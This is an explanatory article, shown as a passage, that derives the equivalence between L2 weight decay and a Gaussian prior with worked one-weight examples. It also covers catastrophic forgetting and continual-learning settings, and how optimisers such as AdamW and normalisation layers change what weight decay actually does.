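# Weight decay as a Gaussian prior, and the Laplace approximation in continual learning

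## What do weight decay, posteriors and forgetting mean?

Weight decay shrinks every weight in a neural network by a small fixed fraction at each training step, which helps keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. In Bayesian terms, and under simple conditions, it finds the most probable weights given the data and a prior assumption that each weight lies near zero, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread. After the network has learned a task, the Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian to summarise what the data have revealed about the weights, and that Gaussian can become the starting assumption for the next task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, built on this with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a training method that penalises departures from the old weights. They designed it to prevent catastrophic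 forgetting, the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on a new one.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Layers of these neurons can represent very complicated functions. Training changes only the weights, not the arrangement of the neurons.

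The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing its slope with respect to each weight and moving each weight a small step downhill. The learning rate controls the size of the step.

Take the smallest possible network, which multiplies its input by a single weight w. Suppose it has two training examples, both with input 1, and their targets are 2.5 and 3.5. Half the squared error, summed over the two, is

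L(w) = ½(w − 2.5)² + ½(w − 3.5)² = (w − 3)² + 0.25

The minimum is at w = 3 and the slope at any point is 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.46, and so on towards 3.

If the weight also shrinks by a tenth at each step (real decay rates are far smaller), its new value is 0.9w − 0.1 × 2(w − 3). It settles at 2, where the pull towards 3 and the shrinkage cancel out. Adding an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of squared weights, to the loss has the same effect here, though not under every optimiser.

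### Losses as negative log-likelihoods

Squared error stops looking like an arbitrary choice once the network's output is treated as a statement of probability. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), the network assigns a probability to every possible output, given an input and a set of weights. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability they assign to the training data. It is a score for weights, with the data held fixed, and it need not add up to 1 over all possible weights.

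Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, works through the case of squared error. Assume that each target t equals the network's output f(x) plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². Then the probability density of one target is

p(t | x, w) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(t − f(x))² / 2σ²)

If the n examples are independent, their densities multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives

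−log p(D | w) = (1/2σ²) Σ (t − f(x))² + n log(σ√(2π))

where D is the whole training set. The last term doesn't contain the weights, so the weights with the smallest squared error are also the weights with the highest likelihood. A different assumption about the noise leads to a different loss. Berzal gets the absolute error, for instance, from noise with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a Gaussian.

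In classification, the network outputs a probability for each class, and the likelihood of an example is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the correct label got a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61.

Multiplying the loss by 1/(2σ²), or dividing it by n as is common, does not move the minimum of the loss alone, but it does affect how much a penalty counts once one is added.

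### Prior, posterior and MAP estimate

Likelihood takes only the data into account. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over the weights after taking the data into account. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, states the rule as likelihood times prior, divided by evidence. The evidence p(D) is the same for all weights, so it only rescales the result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log-likelihood plus log-prior minus a constant, which is why a term in a loss can correspond to a factor in a probability.

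Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, points out that the prior over the weights is usually broad, because we know little about them before training, and that the posterior is more compact, because the data rule out many values. His simplest choice of prior is a Gaussian with mean zero.

A Gaussian over one weight has two parameters: the mean, which is the position of its peak, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. A precision of 100 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so the weight is likely to be close to the mean, while a precision of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 10. Precision makes it easy to multiply two Gaussian curves, because their precisions add and the new mean is the average of the two old means, weighted by precision.

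In the one-weight network, let the prior have mean 0 and precision 1, and let the noise variance be 1. The two examples then give a likelihood curve with its peak at 3 and a precision of 2, one unit from each example. The posterior has precision 1 + 2 = 3 and mean (1 × 0 + 2 × 3)/3 = 2. So there are now three different answers to the question of what the weight is:

- The maximum-likelihood estimate, the weight that makes the data most probable, is 3.
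- The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, the weight at which the posterior density is highest, is 2.
- The full posterior is the whole Gaussian, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.58.

The MAP estimate equals the weight's value after training with weight decay, because an L2 penalty amounts to a zero-mean Gaussian prior on the weight.

Ordinary training returns a single set of weights. Bishop treats this as an approximation to the full Bayesian answer, reasonable if the posterior has a sharp peak. The approximation discards the posterior's width. At input 3, the MAP network outputs 6. The full posterior also predicts 6 on average, but with a standard deviation of 2, because the effect of uncertainty about w grows with the input and adds to the noise. In continual learning, the width also measures how far a weight can move before it conflicts with the data already seen.

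### Curvature and the Hessian

The negative logarithm of the example's posterior is, up to a constant, 1.5(w − 2)², a bowl with its bottom at the MAP estimate. Its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is 3 everywhere, which equals the precision. For any Gaussian with mean m and precision h, the negative logarithm is, up to a constant, the bowl ½h(w − m)², whose second derivative, or curvature, is h. Moving a weight 0.5 away from the bottom raises the negative logarithm by 0.375 if h is 3 and by 37.5 if h is 300, so a steeper bowl constrains the weight more tightly.

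With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Each diagonal entry is the curvature along one weight with the others held fixed, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of weights interact. Suppose a loss depends on two weights only through their sum, as in ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)². Each weight alone has curvature 1, but raising w₁ by 5 and lowering w₂ by 5 leaves the loss unchanged, which can't be seen from the diagonal alone. The full Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so it is very tempting to keep only the diagonal.

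### Catastrophic forgetting

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. "Incrementally" means that new learning should add to the old without overwriting it, something neural networks are bad at.

In the classic case, from 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 "ones" facts of addition, 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the "twos". After a single round of this training, the network could no longer answer the ones properly, and it got worse at even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually, whereas *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*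 (French, 1999) describes the network's forgetting as "anything but gradual".

The many small weight changes made for a new task do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. According to van de Ven and his co-authors, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that they might, and so had expected only mild interference. In the one-weight network, suppose the first two examples are task A, and task B is two examples with input 1 and targets −1.5 and −0.5. Gradient descent on B alone moves the weight from 3 to −1 and raises the loss on A from 0.25 to 16.25, because the loss for B has no term for A that would hold the weight back.

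Although a single weight cannot satisfy both tasks, a large network often can. The same network that forgets when trained on two tasks in sequence learns both when their examples are mixed, so van de Ven and his co-authors conclude that a lack of capacity is not the cause. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that many different settings of the weights perform equally well, so task B probably has a good solution close to the one already found for task A. The difficulty is steering training towards that solution.

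Larger and newer models also forget. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a language model with 2 million parameters on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when the model also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, which is a form of replay. Limited capacity can also cause forgetting in extreme cases. When they trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, it had so little room left that it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports forgetting in language models with up to 12 billion parameters.

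Penalties derived from a posterior are attractive mainly because, unlike replay, they need neither old data nor a good imitation of it. They summarize the old task as numbers attached to the weights.

### Three settings for continual learning

The difficulty of continual learning depends greatly on what the network must do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings.

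In *task-incremental* learning, the network receives the task's identity at test time. It can even have separate output units for each task. Similarly, a person who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which instrument to play.

In *domain-incremental* learning, the possible outputs stay the same while the inputs change, as when a driver meets snow after years of dry roads. The network isn't told which task it is in and doesn't need to work it out. Permuted MNIST, a test that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, is commonly set up this way. The network classifies the same ten handwritten digits in every task, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each one.

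In *class-incremental* learning, new classes arrive and the network must tell them apart from the old ones. A network that learned cats and dogs, and later cows and horses, has to tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw the two in the same round of training. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) gives a harder example, in which the network first learns the digits 1 and 2, then 7 and 8. Each pair is easy to separate, but a handwritten 1 can look very much like a 7.

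Split MNIST can illustrate all three terms. It divides the ten digits into five pairs and presents the pairs one after another. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias trained on this data a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, once in sequence with no protection against forgetting and once on all the pairs together. The figures are average test accuracy over all five pairs.

| Setting | What the network must decide | In sequence | All data together |
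|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of two digits, with the pair known | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | Even or odd, with the pair unknown | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | Which of all ten digits | 19.89% | 98.17% |

Guessing would score 50% in the task-incremental and domain-incremental rows, so 60.13% is about what a network would score if it had forgotten everything but the latest pair. The class-incremental figure is worse, almost exactly what a network would score if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and always got the other eight wrong. A method that does well in one setting may therefore be useless in another, so a claim that a penalty "prevents forgetting" means little unless the reader knows the setting.

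### From one posterior to the next prior

Bayes' rule also works when data arrive in pieces. As Adel describes it, a Bayesian learner starting a new task takes the posterior from the previous tasks as its prior, multiplies it by the likelihood of the new data, and rescales the result.

After task A, the one-weight network's posterior has mean 2 and precision 3. The likelihood from task B's two examples peaks at −1 and has precision 2. Combining them gives precision 5 and mean (3 × 2 + 2 × (−1))/5 = 0.8. Starting from the original prior and using all four examples at once gives the same answer, (1 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 2 × (−1))/5 = 0.8. The sequential learner reaches it using only the mean and precision from task A, without looking at that task's data again.

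The example works out exactly because every curve in it is a Gaussian. The posterior of a real network has a shape far too complicated to store in full, so any practical method has to approximate it. A penalty on the weights can still encode what someone believes before seeing the data, and what they believe after one task can still be the starting belief for the next.

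## Why is an L2 penalty equivalent to a Gaussian prior?

A Gaussian density has the squared weight in its exponent. Taking the negative logarithm removes the exponential and leaves the square, which is the L2 penalty. The derivation is short, but its constants are easy to get wrong, and they determine how strong a belief a given penalty represents.

### The derivation

Suppose that a network has d weights and that, before any data arrive, each weight has its own independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision α. The density of one weight is

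p(wᵢ) = √(α/2π) · exp(−αwᵢ²/2)

Independent densities multiply, so the exponents add:

p(w) = (α/2π)^(d/2) · exp(−(α/2) Σ wᵢ²)

The negative logarithm is

−log p(w) = (α/2) Σ wᵢ² − (d/2) log(α/2π)

The last term doesn't depend on the weights. Neither does the evidence p(D), so Bayes' rule gives

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + (α/2) Σ wᵢ² + constant

The MAP estimate is the weight vector at the posterior's peak, so it minimises the left-hand side. If the training loss is −log p(D | w), the right-hand side is the loss plus an L2 penalty and a constant. The constant doesn't change where the minima are, so the penalised loss has its local and global minima at the same weights as the left-hand side, however complicated the network is.

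Conversely, adding (α/2) Σ wᵢ² to such a loss gives the same weights as assuming a Gaussian prior with precision α. Some programs leave out the factor of ½, so a penalty of c Σ wᵢ² corresponds to a precision of 2c.

The equivalence holds only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, as squared error and cross-entropy are, and α is a known number.

### A regression with one weight

Let the model be y = wx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and suppose that in the training data Σx² = 10 and Σxy = 20. The loss is

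½ Σ (y − wx)² = 5w² − 20w + constant

If the negative log-likelihood of a single weight w has slope 10w − 20, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 2. A zero-mean Gaussian prior with precision α = 10 adds a penalty of 5w², which changes the slope to 20w − 20 and gives a MAP estimate of 1. The estimate is halfway between 2 and the prior mean of 0 because the data and the prior both have a precision of 10.

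A fixed prior has less influence as data accumulate. With ten times as much data of the same kind, Σx² = 100 and Σxy = 200. The prior still adds 10 to the denominator, so the MAP estimate is 200/110, or about 1.82.

### Only the ratio α/β moves the estimate

If the noise has precision β, MacKay writes the function to minimise as

βE_D + αE_W

where E_D is half the sum of squared errors and E_W is half the sum of squared weights. Dividing by β gives E_D + (α/β)E_W, which has its minimum in the same place. In the one-weight example the MAP estimate is 20/(10 + α/β), so α = 10 with β = 1 gives 1, and so does α = 1000 with β = 100.

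The posterior precision, however, is 10β + α, which is 20 in the first case and 2000 in the second. A penalty coefficient used with a plain squared error therefore doesn't specify a prior unless the noise level of the data is also given.

Krogh and Hertz derive the same ratio differently in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They consider a linear network that learns from a "teacher" network of the same form, whose answers contain random errors. The penalty coefficient that minimizes the expected error on new inputs is the variance of the teacher's errors divided by the mean square of its weights. This equals α/β if the prior variance 1/α equals that mean square. Their calculation averages over possible teachers, which is much like having a prior, but it uses only the mean square of the teacher's weights, so this is the best L2 coefficient even if those weights don't follow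 a Gaussian distribution.

### What changes when the loss is an average

Training code usually minimises the average loss over the N training examples, not the sum:

(1/N) Σ lossₙ + (c/2) Σ wᵢ²

The derivation requires the sum of the per-example losses. If the training objective is the average loss plus (c/2) Σ wᵢ², multiplying it by N gives the sum and turns the penalty into (Nc/2) Σ wᵢ², so the prior precision is Nc. If the loss is half the squared error and the noise has precision β, the prior precision is Nβc. N is the size of the whole training set, even if each step uses a small batch, because the batch average estimates the average over the whole set.

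With c = 0.0001 and 50,000 examples, the prior precision is 5, so each weight has a prior standard deviation of about 0.45. With 5 million examples and the same c, the precision is 500 and the standard deviation is about 0.045. Keeping c fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold therefore makes the prior ten times narrower.

The one-weight regression shows the effect. Suppose every example has x = 1 and the targets average 2, so that ten examples give the original sums. The table lists the MAP estimate.

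| Examples | Prior precision fixed at 10 | Coefficient fixed at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the prior tightens at the same rate as the data accumulate, so the estimate never gets closer to 2. c must shrink in proportion to 1/N to keep the prior constant. A fixed c may still work well in practice, but it can't represent a single belief held before seeing the data.

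The same factor matters in continual learning, where a penalty taken from the posterior of task A is added to the summed loss on task B. If the code averages the loss on B, it must also divide the penalty by the number of examples in B.

### Other priors and their penalties

The derivation allows different weights to have different precisions. If each layer has its own, the penalty becomes a sum with a separate α for each layer. Changing the unit of the inputs from metres to centimetres multiplies their values by 100, so the first-layer weights must be 100 times smaller for the network to compute the same function. A single α would penalise these two equivalent networks differently, whereas separate values can compensate for the change. In MacKay's experiments, the evidence tracked the networks' test error very closely, but much less closely when he gave all the weights the same decay rate.

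Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, suggests dividing the weights into at least two groups, those leading into hidden units and those leading into output units. He leaves biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, out of the penalty. In Bayesian terms, this gives the biases a uniform prior, which treats every value as equally plausible.

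The prior can also have a nonzero mean. A Gaussian centred on m gives the penalty (α/2) Σ (wᵢ − mᵢ)², which pulls each weight towards mᵢ. In the one-weight example, a prior with mean 3 and precision 10 makes the slope 20w − 50, so the MAP estimate is 2.5. In continual learning, m is the anchor, which is the weights the network had after the old task. Each weight can also have its own precision.

Changing the shape of the prior changes the penalty more radically. The Laplace distribution, or double-exponential, has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides:

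p(w) = (1/2b) · exp(−|w|/b)

where b is the average absolute size of the weight. Its negative logarithm is |w|/b plus a constant, which is an L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute value of the weight and not to its square.

An L1 penalty can set weights to exactly zero because its pull is the same at every weight size, while the pull of an L2 penalty fades as the weight shrinks. In the one-weight example with b = 0.1, the slope for positive w is 10w − 20 + 10, so the estimate is 1, as it was with the Gaussian. With b = 0.05, the penalty has a slope of 20, enough to cancel the pull of the data at w = 0, so the estimate is 0, and it stays there for any smaller b. The Gaussian estimate, 20/(10 + α), only gets close to zero and is still about 0.02 at α = 1000. Williams points out that a weight can rest at exactly zero under an L2 penalty only if it could have done so with no penalty. He also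 considers a Cauchy prior, whose pull gets weaker for very large weights.

Williams argues that the Laplace distribution is the right prior for most weights in a network. Flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit usually leaves an equivalent network, once the biases are adjusted, so the prior should depend only on a weight's absolute size. If only the average of that size is known, its maximum-entropy distribution is exponential, which gives the signed weight a Laplace distribution. The symmetry argument is sound, but a zero-mean Gaussian has the same symmetry, so the choice of Laplace depends on treating the average absolute size as known. Treating the mean and mean square of the signed weight as known would give a Gaussian by the same method.

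The Laplace distribution and the Laplace approximation are both named after Pierre-Simon Laplace but are otherwise unrelated. The approximation replaces a posterior with a Gaussian, so the resulting penalties are quadratic.

### From ridge regression to Bayesian networks

Statisticians used the L2 penalty long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Arthur Hoerl suggested it in 1962 for regressions with strongly correlated inputs. If two inputs almost always rise and fall together, the data determine the sum of their coefficients well but say little about the difference, and least squares can return a huge positive coefficient beside a huge negative one. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, stabilise the estimate by adding a constant k to the diagonal of a matrix:

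ŵ = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X holds the inputs of one example, y holds the targets, and I is the identity matrix. With one input, the formula reduces to Σxy/(Σx² + k), so k is the ratio α/β. With several inputs, the eigenvalues of XᵀX measure how much information the data provide about different directions in the space of coefficients. In a direction with eigenvalue h, the ridge estimate is h/(h + k) times the least-squares estimate, so the penalty acts mostly where the data provide little information. If k = 1, the estimate keeps 99% of its least-squares value in a direction with eigenvalue 100, but only 1% in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

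Hoerl and Kennard justified the method by proving that some positive k always gives a smaller expected squared distance from the true coefficients than least squares does, because adding a little bias can greatly reduce the variance. However, the values of k that guarantee this improvement depend on the true coefficients, which are unknown.

The 1970 paper already gives the Bayesian interpretation, in a short passage on related work. Each ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²/k. The paper also derives the same estimate without a prior, as the best fit among coefficient vectors of a fixed length. Using an L2 penalty therefore doesn't require any belief about how the weights are distributed, and the equivalence doesn't show that a Gaussian describes them well.

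Weight decay in neural networks began as a practical device. In *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton (1986) trained a small network to distinguish rising signals from level ones in noisy artificial spectrograms. At each update they also shrank every weight by 0.001%, so that weights that did nothing useful would fade away and it would be easier to see what the hidden units had learned. They noted that the shrinkage term −hw comes from the derivative of ½hw², and so described training as a compromise between a small error and a small sum of squared weights, without mentioning a prior.

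Krogh and Hertz credit Hinton's 1987 work with finding that this kind of decay can improve generalisation, meaning performance on new data. They tested it on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English text. They trained a network with about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words. On 1,000 other words, its squared error was clearly lower with weight decay, although the share of wrong phonemes improved less. Decay coefficients of 0.00005, 0.00008 and 0.0001 gave basically the same curves.

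The probabilistic interpretation spread through the field at about the same time. MacKay credits a 1989 paper by Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla with treating a network's error as a likelihood. Buntine and Weigend interpreted the penalty as a prior probability in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) used Bayesian methods to choose the size and type of the weight decay instead of tuning it.

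Wolpert, in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, accepts that the equivalence justifies weight decay if α and β are known, but objects that in real problems they almost never are. One response is to give α a prior of its own and average over it. If that prior is flat from zero to infinity, the penalty changes from (α/2) Σ wᵢ² to

(d/2 + 1) log Σ wᵢ²

which is no longer quadratic. It falls to minus infinity when all the weights are zero, so if the noise level is known, the MAP estimate is zero for every weight, whatever the data are. Wolpert calls this a silly answer and blames the flat prior. The L2 penalty is therefore the result of a Gaussian prior with a fixed precision, and not of a general belief that the weights are Gaussian with some unknown spread.

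### What a MAP estimate leaves out

MacKay points out in *Hyperparameters* that the highest point of a density can be a poor guide to where the probability is. Take 1,000 independent weights, each with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest when all the weights are zero, about 10²¹⁷ times higher than where typical samples fall. Yet 90% of the probability is in a thin shell about 31.6 units from that point, because the shell has far more volume than the region near the peak.

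The peak also depends on which variable we use to describe the weights. In the one-weight example, the posterior over w has mean 1 and precision 20, and its density peaks at w = 1. If we describe the same posterior in terms of log w, ignoring the tiny probability that w is negative, the density peaks at w ≈ 1.05. The change of variable stretches some regions and compresses others, which changes the density but not the probability that w lies between, for example, 0.9 and 1.1.

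The MAP estimate can still be useful despite these two problems. MacKay considers it reasonable to maximise a density when the location of the peak is informative about the whole distribution, as it is when the distribution is roughly Gaussian. In that case, the peak is also close to the mean.

The MAP estimate is a single point, so it leaves out the posterior's width. Compare the original regression, where Σx² = 10 and Σxy = 20, with another where Σx² = 1000 and Σxy = 1010. With noise variance 1 and α = 10, the MAP estimate is 1 in both, but the posterior precision is 20 in the first and 1010 in the second. A network that has to learn a new task can safely change the weight from the first regression far more than the weight from the second, but the trained value is 1 in both cases and doesn't show this difference.

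## Does the weight decay used in practice still act as a Gaussian prior?

The equivalence between an L2 penalty and a Gaussian prior concerns the minimum of the penalised loss. Weight decay shrinks the weights at each training step, and whether this leads to that minimum depends on the optimiser and the network. Most large networks now use the AdamW optimiser and normalisation layers, both of which change the effect of decay.

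### Plain gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Let g be the gradient of the average loss, η the learning rate, and (c/2) Σ wᵢ² the L2 penalty. The penalty adds cw to the gradient, so the step is

w ← w − η(g + cw) = (1 − ηc)w − ηg

The middle expression is a gradient step on the penalised loss. The right-hand expression shrinks every weight by the fraction ηc and adds an ordinary gradient step. The two expressions are equal, so both methods give the same weights throughout training.

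Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that shrinking the weights by a fixed fraction k per step ties the matching penalty to the learning rate η. The penalty's coefficient is c = k/η. With k = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, c is 0.001, which for 50,000 examples means a prior precision of 50. If the learning rate drops to 0.01 during training and k stays the same, the precision jumps to 500. Programs that shrink the weights by ηc per step, with c fixed, avoid this jump.

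### Adam and AdamW

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by −ηm/√v at each step, so a weight whose gradients are always small still changes at a reasonable rate.

If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v too. Take two weights that both equal 1, with c = 0.01 and typical gradients of 10 and 0.1. The penalty pulls on each with a force of 0.01, which Adam turns into 0.001 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, keeps the decay out of the gradient ("decouples" it):

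w ← (1 − ηc)w − ηm/√v

Now both weights shrink by the same fraction. In Loshchilov and Hutter's image-classification experiments, AdamW had about 15% lower test error, in relative terms, than Adam with an L2 penalty.

Adam with an L2 penalty keeps the Gaussian prior, even though it did worse than AdamW. Adam divides the gradient by positive numbers, which changes the path of training but can't turn a nonzero gradient into zero. So if training settles, it settles where g + cw = 0, which is a stationary point of the penalised loss. AdamW settles where cw cancels m/√v, which is generally a different point.

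Polson and Sokolov (2026) state the opposite in *Fast Compute for ML Optimization*, claiming that only decoupled decay preserves the correspondence with a Gaussian prior. They are right about the rate of shrinkage, which is uniform in AdamW as in SGD, but wrong about the MAP estimate, which depends on where training ends.

### What AdamW minimises

Suppose AdamW trains on the whole dataset at every step and the weights have almost stopped moving. Each weight's gradient is then nearly constant, so m is close to g, √v is close to |g|, and m/√v is close to +1 or −1. A weight with a nonzero gradient can stay fixed only if the decay cancels a step of that size, which requires w = ±1/c. Any other weight must have a zero gradient and lie between −1/c and 1/c.

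This solves a different problem, which is to minimise the original loss with no weight larger than 1/c in absolute value. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for this constrained minimum (a KKT point). If the loss is convex, that point is the constrained minimum. The proof requires that the learning rate never increases and that its sum over all steps is infinite. It also requires the running average for v to be at least as long as the one for m.

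The earlier one-weight regression, with loss 5w² − 20w and a maximum-likelihood estimate of 2, shows how different the two problems are.

| Coefficient c | L2 penalty | Full-batch AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

The L2 penalty always moves the estimate a little. AdamW restricts the estimate to between −1/c and 1/c, so it has no effect on the final estimate unless that estimate would otherwise fall outside this range. When it would, the bound alone determines the estimate. The matching prior is uniform within the range and zero outside.

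AdamW's response to rescaling the loss also shows that its weight decay can't be a Gaussian prior. Multiplying the loss by a positive factor leaves AdamW's path unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to √v, because the factor cancels in m/√v. Repeating every example ten times multiplies the summed loss by ten. With a fixed Gaussian prior, the extra evidence would move the MAP estimate towards the data, but AdamW returns the same weights.

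Xie and Li checked the bound by training a small two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. With suitable averaging constants, the largest weight stayed within about 1 for c = 1 and about 0.5 for c = 2, as predicted. With Adam's default constants (0.9 and 0.999), it exceeded these limits. The bound still held approximately when each batch was half the dataset, but they doubt that weights would reach the bound under heavy gradient noise.

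Ordinary training uses small batches, so the noise is usually heavy. In that case v mostly measures the variance of the noise and may change slowly, which makes a simpler calculation relevant. If √v has a fixed value sᵢ for each weight and we ignore momentum, AdamW settles where gᵢ + csᵢwᵢ = 0, and this is a stationary point of

L(w) + (c/2) Σ sᵢwᵢ²

Loshchilov and Hutter prove this case too, although their printed formula has one extra division by the learning rate. The penalty has the form of a Gaussian prior with a separate precision for each weight, but the precisions come from gradients on the training data, so nobody could have held this prior belief before seeing the data.

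"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" describes a Bayesian account of decoupled decay, which it credits to Laurence Aitchison. The account treats training as tracking a moving target, because the best value of one weight changes as the other weights change. It assumes that the best value drifts slightly towards zero before each new batch, which produces the factor (1 − ηc). The decay therefore does reflect a Gaussian belief, but one about how the optimum moves from step to step rather than how large the weights are before training.

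*Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that decay also imposes constraints in two other recent optimisers, Lion and Muon. In the paper's account, decay in Lion bounds the largest weight by 1/c, as in AdamW, while decay in Muon bounds the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input.

Chen and colleagues also tested a form of decay that adds no penalty or constraint. It shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's step is moving that weight towards zero. In the regression above, a weight that starts at 0 climbs to 2 without being decayed, because each step moves it away from zero. In a large network, where many settings of the weights are equally good, the method moves towards settings with smaller weights. It generally gave lower final loss than standard decay in language models with 338 million to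 2 billion parameters. This is good evidence that decay can help training without adding a prior to the objective.

### When a normalisation layer follows

A normalisation layer rescales the outputs of the layer before it to a standard size. If we double all the weights in the earlier layer, its outputs double, but the normalisation cancels the doubling, so the network computes the same function. Such weights are called scale-invariant because the function depends only on their direction.

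When weights are scale-invariant, the loss with an L2 penalty has no minimum. Shrinking the weights lowers the penalty without changing the original loss, so the total keeps falling as their length approaches zero, and at exactly zero the normalised output is undefined. The width of a Gaussian prior also has no effect on the function, because the function depends only on the weights' direction, and a zero-mean Gaussian with the same precision for every weight spreads its probability evenly over all directions.

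Decay still matters, because the length of the weight vector determines how fast its direction changes. Halving the length doubles the gradient, so a step at the same learning rate is twice as long. Since the vector is also half as long, its direction turns about four times as far. Decay therefore acts through this effective learning rate.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, uses this to derive a steady state, following earlier work by Twan van Laarhoven. Changing the length of scale-invariant weights has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length after one SGD step:

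‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηc)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

The gradient step lengthens the vector and the decay shortens it. Setting the old and new lengths equal, and dropping the tiny term in c², gives

‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2c/η)

With η = 0.1 and c = 0.0001, the ratio is 0.045, so each step turns the weights by about a quarter of a degree. Defazio trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs with these settings. The layers started with different ratios, but all soon converged to the predicted one.

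The formula also explains why gradients grow late in long training runs. Most schedules reduce η towards zero at the end, which raises the ratio. Defazio's remedy, reducing c in proportion to η, lowered the loss of a 120-million-parameter language model. A coefficient that follows the learning-rate schedule is hard to interpret as a belief about the weights.

Under AdamW, the size of each step depends little on the size of the gradient, and the weights settle at a different length. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) assumes only that updates eventually become independent of the weights, and derives an expected squared length of about ηU/(2c), where U is the average squared length of m/√v. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the typical size of a weight settles in proportion to √(η/c), regardless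 of its initial size.

Chou's baseline uses η = 0.001 and c = 0.1. If m/√v has an average square of 1 for each weight, the typical weight has a magnitude of about 0.07, while the bound from the full-batch theorem is 10. The bound can therefore be too loose to describe the effect of decay in such a run. Halving the learning rate would also make the weights about 30% smaller, even with the same data and supposed prior. A MAP estimate wouldn't change, because the posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate.

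Researchers disagree about why AdamW beats Adam with an L2 penalty. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that AdamW makes the weights of different layers rotate at similar rates while the L2 version does not, and Defazio makes a similar conjecture. Chou tested this geometric explanation by training an image transformer without the part of the weights' growth that comes from perpendicular updates. It reached 77.15% accuracy, against 77.45% for ordinary AdamW, with nearly the same weight and gradient norms. This casts doubt on the geometric explanation, at least for this kind of network. All these accounts explain weight decay by the dynamics of training and not by a prior.

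### The MAP estimate depends on the coordinates

Even when training does find the peak of a posterior, the peak moves if we describe the weights by a different variable, as in the earlier example with log w. If u replaces w, the density becomes

p(u) = p(w) · |dw/du|

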